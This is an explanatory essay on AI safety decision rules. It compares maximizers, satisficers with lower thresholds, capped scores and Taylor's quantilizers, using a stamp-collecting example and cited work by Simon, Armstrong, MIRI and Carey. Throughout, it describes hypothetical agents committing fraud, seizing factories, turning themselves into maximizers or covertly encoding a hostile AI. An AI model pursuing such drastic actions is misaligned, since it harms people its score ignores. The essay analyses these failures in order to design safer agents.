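# Why "at least this much" is an unsafe goal for satisficing agents, and what an upper bound changes for quantilizers

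## What do maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers do with an estimated value?

A decision rule is the procedure an agent uses to turn its predictions into a choice. The standard rule in the theory of artificial agents is maximization, in which the agent predicts how well each available action would score and takes the one with the highest prediction. AI safety researchers have looked for milder rules because a very capable agent that maximizes one score may seriously damage whatever the score leaves out. Two well-known candidates are satisficing, which accepts any action that scores well enough, and quantilization, which picks at random from the higher-scoring part of ordinary behaviour. Another proposal adds an upper limit, which also rules out actions whose expected score is too high.

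Maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers all start from the agent's estimated value for an action or a policy. A policy specifies which action the agent takes, or the probability that it takes each action, in every situation it might meet. The estimated value is the agent's prediction of the expected score, which is the sum of each possible outcome's score multiplied by its probability. This estimate can mislead because the prediction is wrong, as when an agent expects a profit and makes a loss. It can also mislead when the prediction is accurate but the score omits something people care about, a problem that better forecasting does not fix.

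### Why the score is usually a proxy

A complete score would need a value for every outcome that could matter to anyone. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon complained in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that the classical theory of rational choice demands this. The chooser must attach a definite pay-off to each possible outcome, and so must know what the outcomes are, which leaves "no room in the scheme for 'unanticipated consequences'". Designers of artificial agents face the same demand and usually cannot meet it, so they settle for a proxy, which is something they can measure that tends to go along with what they want, such as profit, clicks or exam marks.

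Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that proxies tend to stop working once people use them as targets. SatisfIA, a research project on non-maximizing agents that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, gives the law in its common form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives an example in *New paper*, its announcement of Jessica Taylor's paper on quantilizers. A maximizer has the task of winning money on the stock market. Its score counts money but not the health of the market, so it has no reason to avoid actions that happen to cause a crash.

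The strength of the pursuit matters because an action's estimated value is the sum of two parts, what the action is really worth to people and the gap between that worth and the estimate. Among the trades an ordinary investor makes, the gap is small, so ranking trades by profit ranks them tolerably well by worth. When a powerful agent searches everything it could do, an action can reach the top of the ranking because it is worth a lot or because its gap is enormous. If gaps can grow much larger than real worth can, the actions with the largest gaps take the top places. For example, betting on a crash and then causing one would rank very high by profit alone. This is an extreme action, meaning one far outside ordinary behaviour, and usually one that pushes the measured score close to its highest or lowest possible value.

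Maximizing is a concern when a capable agent has an incomplete score. Goodhart's law is not a theorem, and how badly a proxy fails depends on how large the gap between the score and the true value can get among the options the agent can reach. A weak agent with few options may never find the bad cases. If the score captured everything that matters, its maximum would be the best available outcome.

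### Simon's satisficing, and the alignment sense of the word

If maximizing a score causes the trouble, an obvious remedy is to accept a score that is good enough. This idea is older than AI safety and began as a solution to a different problem.

In 1955 Simon challenged the "economic man" of economic theory, who surveys all the alternatives and computes which is best. He saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed that they divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory at an "aspiration level", examine alternatives one at a time, and take the first satisfactory one. Someone selling a house, for example, might regard $15,000 as acceptable. The seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One of Simon's answers to this objection was that offers often arrive in sequence, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before the next comes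 in.

Satisficing can greatly reduce the search an agent has to do. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. A player who looks for a clearly won position rather than the best possible one needs to examine far fewer. In two positions that Simon tried himself, the number fell below 100. He added that the aspiration level rises when an agent finds satisfactory alternatives easily and falls when it finds them scarce.

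So satisficing in the original sense is a way to stop searching, used because looking further takes time and information. The chooser is still willing to receive more than the threshold. In the appendix to the same article, Simon's seller sets an acceptance price each day, and if several offers beat it on one day, he takes the highest. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, surveyed more than sixty years of later work and found that this kind of rule typically does worse than optimizing under risk (roughly, where the chooser knows the probabilities) but can do very well under uncertainty, where the chooser does not know them.

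Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, use the word in a simpler sense. For them, a satisficer is an agent whose goal is a constraint on acceptable actions, whose estimated value must reach a threshold t (E[U] ≥ t). MIRI describes satisficing as "selecting actions that achieve some minimal threshold of expected utility", where utility is the score. *Aspiration based Q-learning*, the write-up of an internship that Heitzig supervised, gives the example of an agent that tries to get at least a set number of apples. In *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, a post from the SatisfIA project, a satisficing agent would aim for an expected Total of at least some given value, where the Total is the sum of a measured quantity over a whole task.

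An early form of this second sense appears in Simon's own work. He observed that in linear programming, one can drop the instruction to maximize the pay-off and instead add a minimum pay-off to the constraints that a plan must meet. Any plan that meets them all will do, and nobody needs to check whether a better one exists. An earlier draft, Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953), lists a rule that requires the expected pay-off to be at least some constant k, which is the alignment condition in different notation. But the draft also lists a stricter rule under which every possible outcome must reach k, and the published article builds its basic procedure on that stricter idea. For example, a bet that pays 100 or nothing with equal chances has an expected pay-off of 50, so it meets a requirement that the expected pay-off be at least 40 but not a requirement that every outcome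 pay at least 40.

The two senses of satisficing differ in whether they include a search. Simon noted that his rules don't guarantee that a satisfactory alternative exists, or that there is only one. When there are several, the order of examination determines the choice, as when a seller accepts the first bid that meets the price set for a house. The condition E[U] ≥ t specifies no such order, so it separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones but doesn't determine which acceptable action the agent takes.

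SatisfIA's own description of satisficing is somewhere between the two. In it, the agent has an objective in which more is better, but the objective is imperfect, and maximizing it would have drawbacks that it doesn't measure. The agent therefore stops looking for further increases once the score reaches a certain value. As in Simon's description, the agent stops a search, but the reason is now the proxy problem rather than the effort of searching.

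### The three rules, exactly

Let a stand for an action and s for an outcome, let P(s | a) be the probability the agent assigns to outcome s if it takes action a, and let U(s) be the score of that outcome. The estimated value of the action is then

E[U | a] = Σ P(s | a) · U(s), summed over all outcomes s.

The same definitions work for policies if a stands for a policy.

A maximizer takes an action a whose estimated value is at least as high as that of every other available action, so E[U | a] = max E[U | b] over all available b. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, an overview of the SatisfIA project's work, adds the condition that the agent's decision procedure must take in an objective function and run an optimization algorithm on it. Without that condition every agent would be a maximizer, because for any action one can invent, after the fact, a function that is highest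 for that action.

A satisficer takes any action a with E[U | a] ≥ t. If no action reaches t, the threshold has to come down, much as Simon's aspiration level does. The SatisfIA overview describes satisficing as a special case of aiming for an expected value within a range, where the top of the range is the most the agent could achieve.

A quantilizer also needs a base distribution, written γ, which is a probability distribution over actions that its designers take to be fairly safe. The MIRI notice suggests weighting each action by how likely a human is to perform it. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that sorts the actions by expected utility and returns a random action from the top q proportion of the base distribution. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 10 per cent.

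"Top 10 per cent" here means the top 10 per cent of the probability, not of the list of actions. For example, a hypothetical commuter walks to work on 60 of 100 mornings, takes the bus on 30 and takes a taxi on 10. The taxi is the fastest option and walking is the slowest. A 0.4-quantilizer that ranks by speed keeps the fastest 40 mornings, which are the 10 taxi rides and the 30 bus rides, and draws one of them at random. It therefore takes the taxi with probability 1/4 and the bus with probability 3/4. A 0.2-quantilizer keeps the fastest 20 mornings, which are the 10 taxi rides and 10 of the bus rides, so it takes the taxi or the bus with probability 1/2 each.

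In general, let H(a) be the total base probability of all the actions that rank above a (with some fixed order for ties). The quantilizer takes action a with probability

min( γ(a), max(0, q − H(a)) ) / q.

The numerator is the part of a's base probability that falls within the top q. Dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to 1 again, and the quantilizer's safety guarantee also comes from this step. At q = 1, nothing is excluded and the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, the agent becomes a maximizer over the actions that have nonzero probability under the base distribution. MIRI therefore describes a quantilizer with a human base distribution as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

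MIRI also presents quantilization as a formalization of satisficing, and both rules accept options that are good enough. But a satisficer's threshold t is a score, while a quantilizer's q is a share of ordinary behaviour, and the score at which that share begins depends on what ordinary behaviour achieves.

The SatisfIA project uses the word "quantilizer" in two senses. Its glossary follows Taylor, whose quantilizer chooses at random among the actions that rank above a given quantile of a base distribution. Elsewhere in the project's writing, the word covers any agent that chooses at random among the policies whose estimated value lies above a threshold. This looser kind of agent is a satisficer with a random choice among the acceptable options, and it needs no base distribution. The two kinds can behave differently even when they allow the same options. If the commuter's threshold admits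 the taxi and the bus, a uniform random choice gives each a probability of 1/2, whereas the 0.4-quantilizer takes the taxi only a quarter of the time, because the commuter herself seldom does. Below, "quantilizer" has Taylor's meaning unless stated otherwise.

### Six plans for collecting stamps

The following invented example compares the rules. An agent has the task of collecting stamps, and its score is the number of stamps it obtains. It can choose from six plans. A plan's base probability is the chance that a person with the same task would carry it out, and its expected stamps are the agent's estimated value for the plan.

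| Plan | Base probability | Expected stamps | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.40 | 0 | No |
| Buy locally | 0.35 | 40 | No |
| Order online | 0.15 | 90 | No |
| Order in bulk | 0.09 | 110 | No |
| Commit fraud | 0.009 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Seize printing factories | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | Yes |

Suppose that the stamp predictions are all accurate. The score is still a proxy, because fraud and the seizure of factories hurt people and the stamp count doesn't measure that harm. The maximizer picks the plan with the largest of the six numbers in the third column, so it seizes the printing factories. It ignores the base probabilities, so it would pick the same plan even if only one person in a billion would ever do this.

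## Why does asking for "at least" a certain value still permit extreme actions?

Suppose the stamp-collecting agent is a satisficer, and its designers require at least 100 expected stamps. Three of the six plans fall short. Ordering in bulk (110), committing fraud (1,000), and seizing the printing factories (1,000,000) all meet the requirement. The designers probably had something like the bulk order in mind when they picked 100, but their requirement doesn't distinguish it from the two harmful plans.

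### Why the maximum always passes

This isn't a quirk of the six plans. It follows from the form of the requirement:

1. The condition E[U | a] ≥ t divides the available actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones.
2. If some action b is acceptable, then E[U | b] ≥ t. The maximizing action a* has, by definition, an estimated value at least as high as b's. So E[U | a*] ≥ E[U | b] ≥ t, and a* is acceptable as well.
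3. The condition therefore rules out the maximizing action only when it rules out every action. If the agent stays away from the maximum, the reason must lie in how it chooses among the acceptable actions.

Sometimes there is no best action, because for every action there is another with a slightly higher estimated value. The threshold still doesn't limit how far the agent may go, since for every acceptable action there is a higher-valued one that is also acceptable.

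Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, and raising it makes the problem worse. At t = 40, five plans are acceptable and two of them are harmful. At t = 100, two of three are harmful. At t = 500, only fraud and the seizure remain, and at t = 2,000 the satisficer has to seize the factories, just as the maximizer does. A lower threshold adds harmless plans to the list, but it never removes a harmful plan that a higher threshold allowed.

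In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a satisficer as an agent that maximizes g(E[U]), where E[U] is expected utility and g is a step function equal to 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it. Because g never decreases as E[U] rises, a satisficer may choose any policy a maximizer would, though the reverse doesn't hold. Armstrong writes that people hoped satisficers would avoid the side effects of extreme policies, but "they don't *preclude* following such a policy".

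The SatisfIA researchers draw the same contrast when they introduce their own algorithm, which aims for an expected Total equal to a given value. They write that an agent that aims for at least that value "would thus still be happy to maximize Total". "Happy" here means that maximizing would fully meet the agent's goal, not that the agent prefers to maximize.

The argument applies to any quantity for which a designer sets a minimum. Simon's stricter rule, which requires every possible outcome to reach k, excludes some gambles with a high expected value, but the plan with the highest guaranteed result still passes whenever any plan does. Likewise, if the rule requires a minimum probability of success, the plan most likely to succeed passes whenever any plan does. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI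 whose task is to paint one car pink. The score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so the expected score is the probability of success. A rule that accepts any policy with an expected score of at least 0.95 permits a modest paint job, but it also permits a policy that raises the probability to 0.99999999, however much of the world the agent has to rearrange to do so.

Some form of maximizing remains acceptable even when an agent has several thresholds. Suppose it needs E[U₁] ≥ N₁ and E[U₂] ≥ N₂. The plan that maximizes U₁ alone may now fail the requirement on U₂. But if any plan meets both requirements, so does the plan that maximizes the smaller of the two margins, E[U₁] − N₁ and E[U₂] − N₂. Readers debated this under an earlier post by Armstrong, *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). One suggested that an agent with thresholds for a large share of the hundreds or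 thousands of things people care about would struggle to find a plan that ruins the rest, since these things tend to go together. Another replied that many thresholds amount to a single threshold on a combined score, which is logically correct but doesn't answer the practical suggestion. For example, requiring at least 99 per cent of the stamps to come from willing sellers would rule out seizing the factories, but designers have to think of such requirements in advance.

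### How the agent chooses among acceptable plans

The threshold doesn't determine which of the three acceptable plans the agent takes, but people can easily assume it makes the agent cautious. In the discussion of Armstrong's 2011 post, one reader imagined a choice between 20 paperclips for certain and a 90 per cent chance of an astronomically large number, with nothing otherwise, and expected a satisficer to prefer the certain 20. But both options meet the post's target of nine expected paperclips, so a satisficer is indifferent between them and, as another reader answered, needs a tie-breaker.

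One possible tie-breaker is to choose the acceptable plan with the highest estimated value. With this rule, the stamp collector seizes the factories, because it behaves exactly like a maximizer whenever any plan reaches the threshold of 100.

A designer who wanted a mild agent wouldn't choose this rule on purpose, but could end up with it by accident. Arbital points out that at many steps in an agent's reasoning, taking the top-ranked solution is just as easy as taking a random high-ranking one. For example, software that has already sorted its plans by value has the maximum at the head of the list. An agent that can quickly evaluate all six plans is like Simon's house seller, who takes the highest bid when several good ones arrive on the same day. Taking the maximum is also natural if a higher score still counts as better, as it does in SatisfIA's description of satisficing. The project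 gives this as a reason for not adopting satisficing, because an objective function is still exposed to Goodhart's law even if the agent pursues it only part of the way.

A uniform random choice gives each acceptable plan a probability of 1/3, so the agent does harm in two cases out of three. On average it collects about 333,700 stamps, more than 3,000 times what the designers asked for. The probability of harm also depends on how one counts plans. If the agent distinguishes eight ways of seizing the factories, nine of the ten acceptable plans are harmful, although nothing about the world has changed. A more inventive agent will think of more variants, and many of them may be variants of drastic plans. Choosing at random therefore doesn't make an agent mild unless the probabilities are assigned sensibly.

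The agent could also take the first acceptable plan it finds, as Simon's chooser does.

### When search order protects, and when it doesn't

If the agent goes through the six plans from the most common to the least common, it rejects the first three and stops at the bulk order, before it considers fraud. Searching in this order gives some protection, and it probably explains much of why satisficing seems harmless in people. Someone who needs 100 stamps thinks of shops and websites long before crime, and has no reason to keep looking once a website has enough.

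The protection holds only if ordinary plans come up early, at least one of them is good enough, and the agent stops when it finds one. The second condition fails if the designers ask for too much. With a threshold of 500, an agent that considers the same plans in the same sequence rejects the bulk order and accepts fraud.

A capable agent may also consider plans in a different order than a person would. It might try plans with few steps first, because they take little computation to evaluate. A bulk order is far simpler for a person than taking over a factory, but the reverse could be true for an agent that is very good at breaking into computer systems. A bulk order requires a supplier, a budget and somebody's approval, while redirecting a factory's output might take a single intrusion. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* relies on this kind of comparison. When the intended strategy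 is complicated and a drastic shortcut is simple, the shortcut is the easier way to reach the threshold. Armstrong's example of a shortcut is an agent that turns itself into a maximizer.

Uncertainty about the estimates can also favour the extreme plan. If the agent's prediction for the bulk order is 10 per cent too high, the true figure is about 100, and a slightly larger error puts it below the threshold. The seizure would still bring in ten times the required number even if its prediction were a thousand times too high. An agent that has only rough estimates, and accepts a plan once it is confident that the plan clears the threshold, will therefore approve the seizure after less work than the bulk order needs.

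Simon's reason for stopping early was that search takes time and effort. That reason weakens as search gets easier, and a fast planner may find every option before choosing one. Designers can still keep such an agent safe by controlling the order of its search and making it stop early. The safety then comes from the design of the search, and the same threshold with a different search would not provide it.

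### A cap on the score is a different goal

People sometimes describe a satisficer as an agent whose score stops rising once it has enough. In that case, the collector maximizes E[min(U, 100)], where U is the number of stamps, so stamps beyond 100 don't raise its score. This differs from requiring E[U] ≥ 100 because the cap applies to each outcome before the agent takes the average.

A comment on Armstrong's 2011 post uses an extreme gamble to show the difference between setting a minimum expected value and capping the value of each outcome. Suppose the target is nine paperclips, and a plan has a probability of 10<sup>−100</sup> of producing 10<sup>101</sup> of them. The expected number is 10, so the plan satisfies a requirement of at least nine expected paperclips, even though it will almost certainly produce none. If the agent caps each outcome at nine first, the gamble is worth only 9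 × 10<sup>−100</sup>, so the agent would much rather make nine paperclips.

So a cap removes the incentive to pursue enormous scores, but it doesn't make the agent settle for a good chance of success. The following example has three ways to get stamps, and failure always yields 0.

| Plan | Result if it succeeds | Probability of success | E[U] | E[min(U, 100)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 0.98 | 98 | 98 |
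| Drastic | 100 | 0.9999 | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| Long shot | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

A maximizer without a cap takes the long shot, because its expected value of 1,000 is the highest. With the score capped at 100, the maximizer must take the drastic plan, because its expected score of 99.99 is higher than the third plan's 98. A satisficer that requires E[U] ≥ 95 may take any of the three. If the threshold applies to the capped score instead, the long shot no longer qualifies, but the satisficer may still take either of the other two.

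The capped maximizer is in one respect worse than the satisficer, because it must choose the drastic plan, while the satisficer is only permitted to. In Arbital's pink car example, the score can't exceed 1, but a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success still ranks above one with 0.999, and there may always be a little more probability to gain by using more energy. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes the same problem in an agent that wants only ten paperclips. After it has apparently made them, it always gains more by becoming surer of the count than by doing nothing, so it may keep building equipment for checking. The summary suggests that short time horizons would reduce the value of such long-term investments. A deadline would cut off endless checking, but it wouldn't change the choice between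 98 and 99.99 if both plans finish in time.

A cap on the score is different from an upper bound on the acceptable expected value. With scores capped at 100, no plan's expected score can exceed 100, so requiring "at most 100" would exclude nothing. The agent still tries to get as close to the cap as possible. To exclude any plan, an upper bound must be lower than the highest expected value the agent could achieve. If the agent had to keep E[U] between 95 and 99, for example, the ordinary plan would pass and the drastic one, at 99.99, would fail.

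Capping the score does have an advantage over maximizing the raw score. A reader of *Agents that don't become maximisers* observed that the world with the highest possible U is especially likely to look good only by that measure. With a cap, every world that reaches it counts as equally good, including some quite ordinary ones. The cap also makes reliability matter more than size. Suppose a drastic plan has a 0.97 probability of yielding a million stamps. Without a cap it is worth 970,000, far more than the ordinary plan's 98. With a cap of 100 it is worth 97, slightly less than the ordinary plan. Human resistance can therefore deter a capped maximizer by making drastic plans a little less dependable than ordinary ones. But this protection ends once the agent is capable enough to make a drastic plan more dependable.

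### Permitting an extreme action is not choosing it

The argument so far shows that a satisficer may take an extreme action, but not that it will. This is the best defence of plain satisficing, and it is partly convincing. Unlike a maximizer, a satisficer can pass over the action with the highest estimated value, and once it finds an ordinary plan that meets the threshold, its goal gives it no reason to look for a better one.

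A comment under *Agents that don't become maximisers* defends satisficers with a numerical example. Suppose an agent must achieve an expected score between 0.8 and 1, where 1 is the highest score possible, so the upper limit has no effect and the agent is an ordinary satisficer. A plan with a 90 per cent chance of scoring 1 meets the requirement. If the agent considers that its sensors and calculations might be wrong, the chance perhaps falls to 89 per cent, which is still enough, so the agent doesn't need to keep checking its work as Bostrom's paperclip maker does. The same comment says the original hope was that satisficers would make a half-hearted effort, but that a satisficer can choose the optimal maximizing policy instead.

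Another argument for optimism appears in the comments on Armstrong's 2011 post. A satisficer might avoid trying to take over the world because the attempt would provoke opposition and might fail, whereas people would probably grant more modest demands. This is plausible if the agent cares about the reliability of success, but less convincing if it cares only whether the expected value reaches a threshold. If resistance cut the expected yield of seizing the factories by 99 per cent, the plan would still be worth 10,000 stamps, a hundred times the requirement. The opposition would matter only if the agent's way of choosing among acceptable plans favoured dependable ones, and the threshold doesn't create that preference.

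The reassurance this defence gives therefore depends on what the designers know about how the agent chooses. If they know that it tries familiar plans first and stops at the first success, they have good reason to expect a bulk order. If they know only that it requires at least 100 stamps, they can't rule out the seizure or say how likely it is. They could easily know this little about an agent produced by training rather than one whose search somebody wrote by hand.

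Armstrong tried to list what a satisficer would need to be as limited as people imagine. *Defining a limited satisficer* proposes, among other conditions, that the agent should not have large impacts for small gains in its score, but notes that this depends on being able to measure impact. He also suggests that the agent should learn which variables people care about and keep them in their usual range instead of setting them to extreme values. Such a range limits a variable from above as well as below, which a minimum score does not do.

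## How far does a quantilizer limit extreme actions?

A quantilizer has no upper limit on the score either. With q = 0.10, a quantilizer for the stamp task chooses among the bulk order, the fraud and the seizure of the factories, the same three plans that a requirement of at least 100 stamps allows. But unlike the threshold, the quantilizer's base distribution determines how likely each plan is. Taylor's central result uses these probabilities to limit the expected harm, even when the designers don't know which plans are harmful.

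### Where the 1/q guarantee comes from

A quantilizer keeps the top q of the base probability and draws an action from it. In the stamp example with q = 0.10, the seizure contributes 0.001, the fraud 0.009 and the bulk order 0.09, which add up to 0.10. Dividing each by 0.10 gives a 1 per cent chance of the seizure, 9 per cent of the fraud and 90 per cent of the bulk order.

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. The agent keeps at most γ(a) of the action's base probability and then divides by q, so

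Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as the money that other people lose because of action a. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E<sub>Q</sub>[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ γ(a) · c(a) / q = E<sub>γ</sub>[c] / q.

A q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of following the base distribution γ. According to MIRI, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of γ, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times that of γ.

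The derivation doesn't depend on what c measures, so the same factor applies to market crashes, injuries and any other harm, and the designers don't have to list the harms in advance. The other rules give no comparable guarantee. A satisficer that picks uniformly among its three acceptable plans makes the seizure 333 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and a maximizer makes it 1,000 times as likely.

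Under a uniform random choice, splitting an action into many variants makes it more likely to be chosen. The quantilizer's guarantee avoids this problem. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* asked whether a superintelligence could generate thousands of trivial variations on an effective but dangerous action. Under Taylor's definition, this would gain nothing, because the variants have to share the original action's base probability. Eight ways of seizing the factories with a combined base probability of 0.001 still have a combined probability of at most 1 per cent under a 0.1-quantilizer.

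### The stamp plans at different values of q

| q | Plans the agent may draw | Probability of harm | Probability of seizure | Expected stamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All six | 1% | 0.1% | 1,046 |
| 0.5 | All except doing nothing | 2% | 0.2% | 2,085 |
| 0.2 | Online, bulk, fraud, seizure | 5% | 0.5% | 5,140 |
| 0.1 | Bulk, fraud, seizure | 10% | 1% | 10,189 |
| 0.01 | Fraud, seizure | 100% | 10% | 100,900 |
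| 0.001 | Seizure | 100% | 100% | 1,000,000 |

The row for q = 1 shows the human record, with harm in 1 per cent of cases. At q = 0.001 the agent behaves exactly like a maximizer, so lowering q further changes nothing.

At q = 0.1 the probability of harm is 10 per cent, the most the guarantee allows (0.01/0.10). The quantilizer reaches this worst case because the two harmful plans have the highest estimated values, so it keeps all their base probability. This will be common wherever drastic actions score well, which is where people want protection.

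The expected number of stamps is misleading here, because no plan yields close to 10,189. The agent places a bulk order and gets 110 stamps in nine runs out of ten. The 1 per cent chance of a seizure accounts for 10,000 of the expected stamps. A designer who compared only the averages would think that quantilizing had improved on human performance almost tenfold, when nearly all of the improvement comes from making the seizure more likely.

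According to *explained simply quantilizers*, quantilizers choose from many mild actions and very few extreme ones, so the chance of an extreme action is minuscule, but this is true only if extreme actions are rare enough in the base distribution. If one person in a million would seize the factories, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so at most once in 100,000 runs. With the numbers in the table, it does so once in 100, which is a high risk for such an event. The guarantee limits how much the agent multiplies a risk, and it gives no protection once q is as small as the base probability of harm. In the stamp example, that happens at q = 0.01.

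### Why no other policy does better under the same constraint

Suppose the designers require that, for every possible non-negative cost, the agent's expected cost be at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest estimated value of any policy that meets this constraint.

To prove this, suppose an action a has a cost of 1/γ(a) and every other action has a cost of zero. The expected cost is then 1 under the base distribution and P(a)/γ(a) under a policy P. The constraint limits the expected cost under P to 1/q, so P(a) can't exceed γ(a)/q. The same reasoning applies to every action, so each has its own cap. The quantilizer gets the highest estimated value within these caps by giving the top-ranked action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

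With q = 0.1, the caps for the stamp plans are 1 per cent for the seizure, 9 per cent for fraud and 90 per cent for the bulk order. The quantilizer reaches all three caps. A policy that ordered in bulk with probability 0.9 and online with probability 0.1 would also satisfy the constraint and would never do any harm. But it would yield only 108 expected stamps, compared with the quantilizer's 10,189, so it is far worse by Taylor's standard. The quantilizer is optimal by that standard because it gives the harmful plans as much probability as the constraint permits, and removing the top of the distribution would make it suboptimal.

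The result is more appealing if the designers know nothing about where the harm lies. The bulk order might then be the harmful plan, and estimated value is their only reason to prefer one way of satisfying the constraint to another. If they suspect that harm is concentrated among the highest-scoring plans, as Goodhart's law suggests, the constraint does not reflect that suspicion.

### What the base distribution has to provide

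MIRI warns that quantilization "depends strongly on how we specify the action distribution γ". In one of its examples, an AI system tasked with reducing cancer could lower the cancer rate by giving people some other fatal disease. If γ gives this strategy a very low probability, a quantilizer is unlikely to adopt it, however high it scores. The same is true of another example, handing the task to a maximizer, which is an easy way for a satisficer to reach its threshold. If one person in 10,000 would do that, a 0.1-quantilizer does it with a probability of at most one in 1,000.

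Human behaviour is an obvious choice for γ, but it includes fraud. The guarantee also depends on an action's cost when the agent carries it out, which may be much higher than when a person does. Suppose a few people in every thousand would try to break into a factory's computers, and nearly all of them would fail. If the designers define the action as "break into the factory's computers", a skilled agent will succeed where the people failed, so the base distribution is much less safe than the human record suggests. Defining actions as individual keystrokes avoids this, because γ then includes the failed attempts. But the agent would then quantilize once per keystroke, and the guarantee weakens when an agent quantilizes many times.

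### When hidden effects can also be good

A limit on harm doesn't show that quantilizing is worthwhile, since the agent could avoid the extra risk by copying people. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compares the two options by splitting an action's true performance into an explicit reward U, which the agent knows, and an implicit reward I, which it doesn't. In the stamp example, U is the number of stamps and I is everything else people care about. Carey assumes that the demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution, are adequate, meaning that their average implicit reward is at least some value −k. The idea is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions has to show it in the demonstrations.

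Suppose first that the implicit reward is never positive, so that hidden effects can only be bad. Then the true performance of a q-quantilizer is at least

E<sub>Q</sub>[U] − k/q.

A smaller q raises the first term because the agent picks higher-scoring actions, but it also increases the possible hidden loss. Quantilizing is worthwhile if some fairly common actions score much better than average. If all ordinary actions score about the same, the agent gains nothing by departing from them.

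In the stamp example, a small change in the harm can tip this balance. Suppose the harm from the fraud and the seizure exactly cancels the stamps they bring in. The average hidden loss under the base distribution is then 0.009 × 1,000 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,009. Copying people is worth 1,046.4 − 1,009 = 37.4 stamps, and a 0.1-quantilizer is worth 10,189 − 10,090 = 99, so quantilizing is better. But if the harm is twice as large as the gain in stamps, copying people is worth −972 and the quantilizer −9,991. The two options are equally good when the harm exceeds the gain by only about 0.7 per cent. Most people would think that seizing factories does far more harm than that, so they should prefer copying people to using this quantilizer.

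The guarantee is weaker if hidden effects can also be good. Carey shows that if an action's implicit reward can be as high as b > 0, the quantilizer's guaranteed performance falls by a further b(1 − q)/q. Hidden benefits in some demonstrations can offset hidden losses in others, so the average may be respectable even when some losses are large.

If hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Suppose an agent has two ordinary actions, each with a base probability of 0.5. One has a hidden benefit of a million and the other a hidden loss of a million, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the harmful action scores one point higher, a 0.5-quantilizer always takes it and loses a million. Doubling the average of zero still gives zero, which does not predict this loss. Taylor's bound still holds for the losses alone, but the base distribution's expected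 loss was already half a million, and the quantilizer doubles it while losing the benefits that offset it. MIRI reports that Taylor recognized this weakness, which appears when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Carey also considers the reverse of the first case, in which hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not. Either maximizing or imitating then gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers, and quantilizing never does. For example, if no action can have a hidden loss of more than 50 stamps, a maximizer is guaranteed at least the highest available score minus 50.

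So the argument for quantilizing assumes that hidden effects are mostly bad and possibly very large. This assumption seems reasonable for a narrow task such as collecting stamps, where an unusual method is much more likely to cause a disaster than a huge benefit. It is harder to defend for an agent that runs a company or advises a government, because ordinary decisions there can do enormous good or enormous harm.

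Carey's results count against one popular alternative, which is to add a reward for imitation to the agent's score and then pick the single best action. Suppose the stamp collector maximizes U + λ ln γ(a), where the second term penalizes rare plans and λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent is certain to seize the factories if λ is below about 166,900 and does nothing if λ is above that, so it never chooses the bulk order. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 spreads its choice over several actions, so its probability of seizing the factories can't exceed 1 per cent.

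### Repeating the draw

The factor of 1/q applies to one draw. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of five steps, with q = 0.1, can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10<sup>5</sup> = 100,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

For example, suppose taking over a factory's computers requires five steps. At each step, one person in ten would choose the bolder option, independently of the earlier steps. A person would then have a one in 100,000 chance of completing all five. If the bolder option always has the highest estimated value, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it at every step, since it makes up exactly the top tenth of the base distribution. The agent therefore always completes the takeover, although no single step is especially unusual.

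Taylor compares separate and joint quantilizing in an example with two games. In each game the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility, the base distribution is uniform, and q is 1/8. If the agent quantilizes each game separately, both numbers are always at least 0.875. Such pairs make up 1/64 of the base distribution, so the agent makes them 64 times as likely. If it instead ranks whole pairs and keeps the top eighth, it draws from all pairs whose sum is at least 1.5, and no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely. Joint quantilizing is safer but scores lower, with an average total of about 1.67, compared with 1.88 for separate quantilizing and 1 for the base distribution.

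If the total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual steps, the original guarantee still holds, because each step's expected cost, and therefore the sum, grows by a factor of at most 1/q. The factor of 100,000 applies to harm that comes from a combination of steps. In Taylor's example, an AI system buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution gives each option a probability of 1/2. Another computer happens to record the trades as zeros and ones, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. The trades could encode a hostile AI, even though none of them was more than twice as likely as under the base distribution. The example shows why assuming that costs add up can be dangerous, though Taylor doesn't claim that quantilizing each step separately would produce this sequence.

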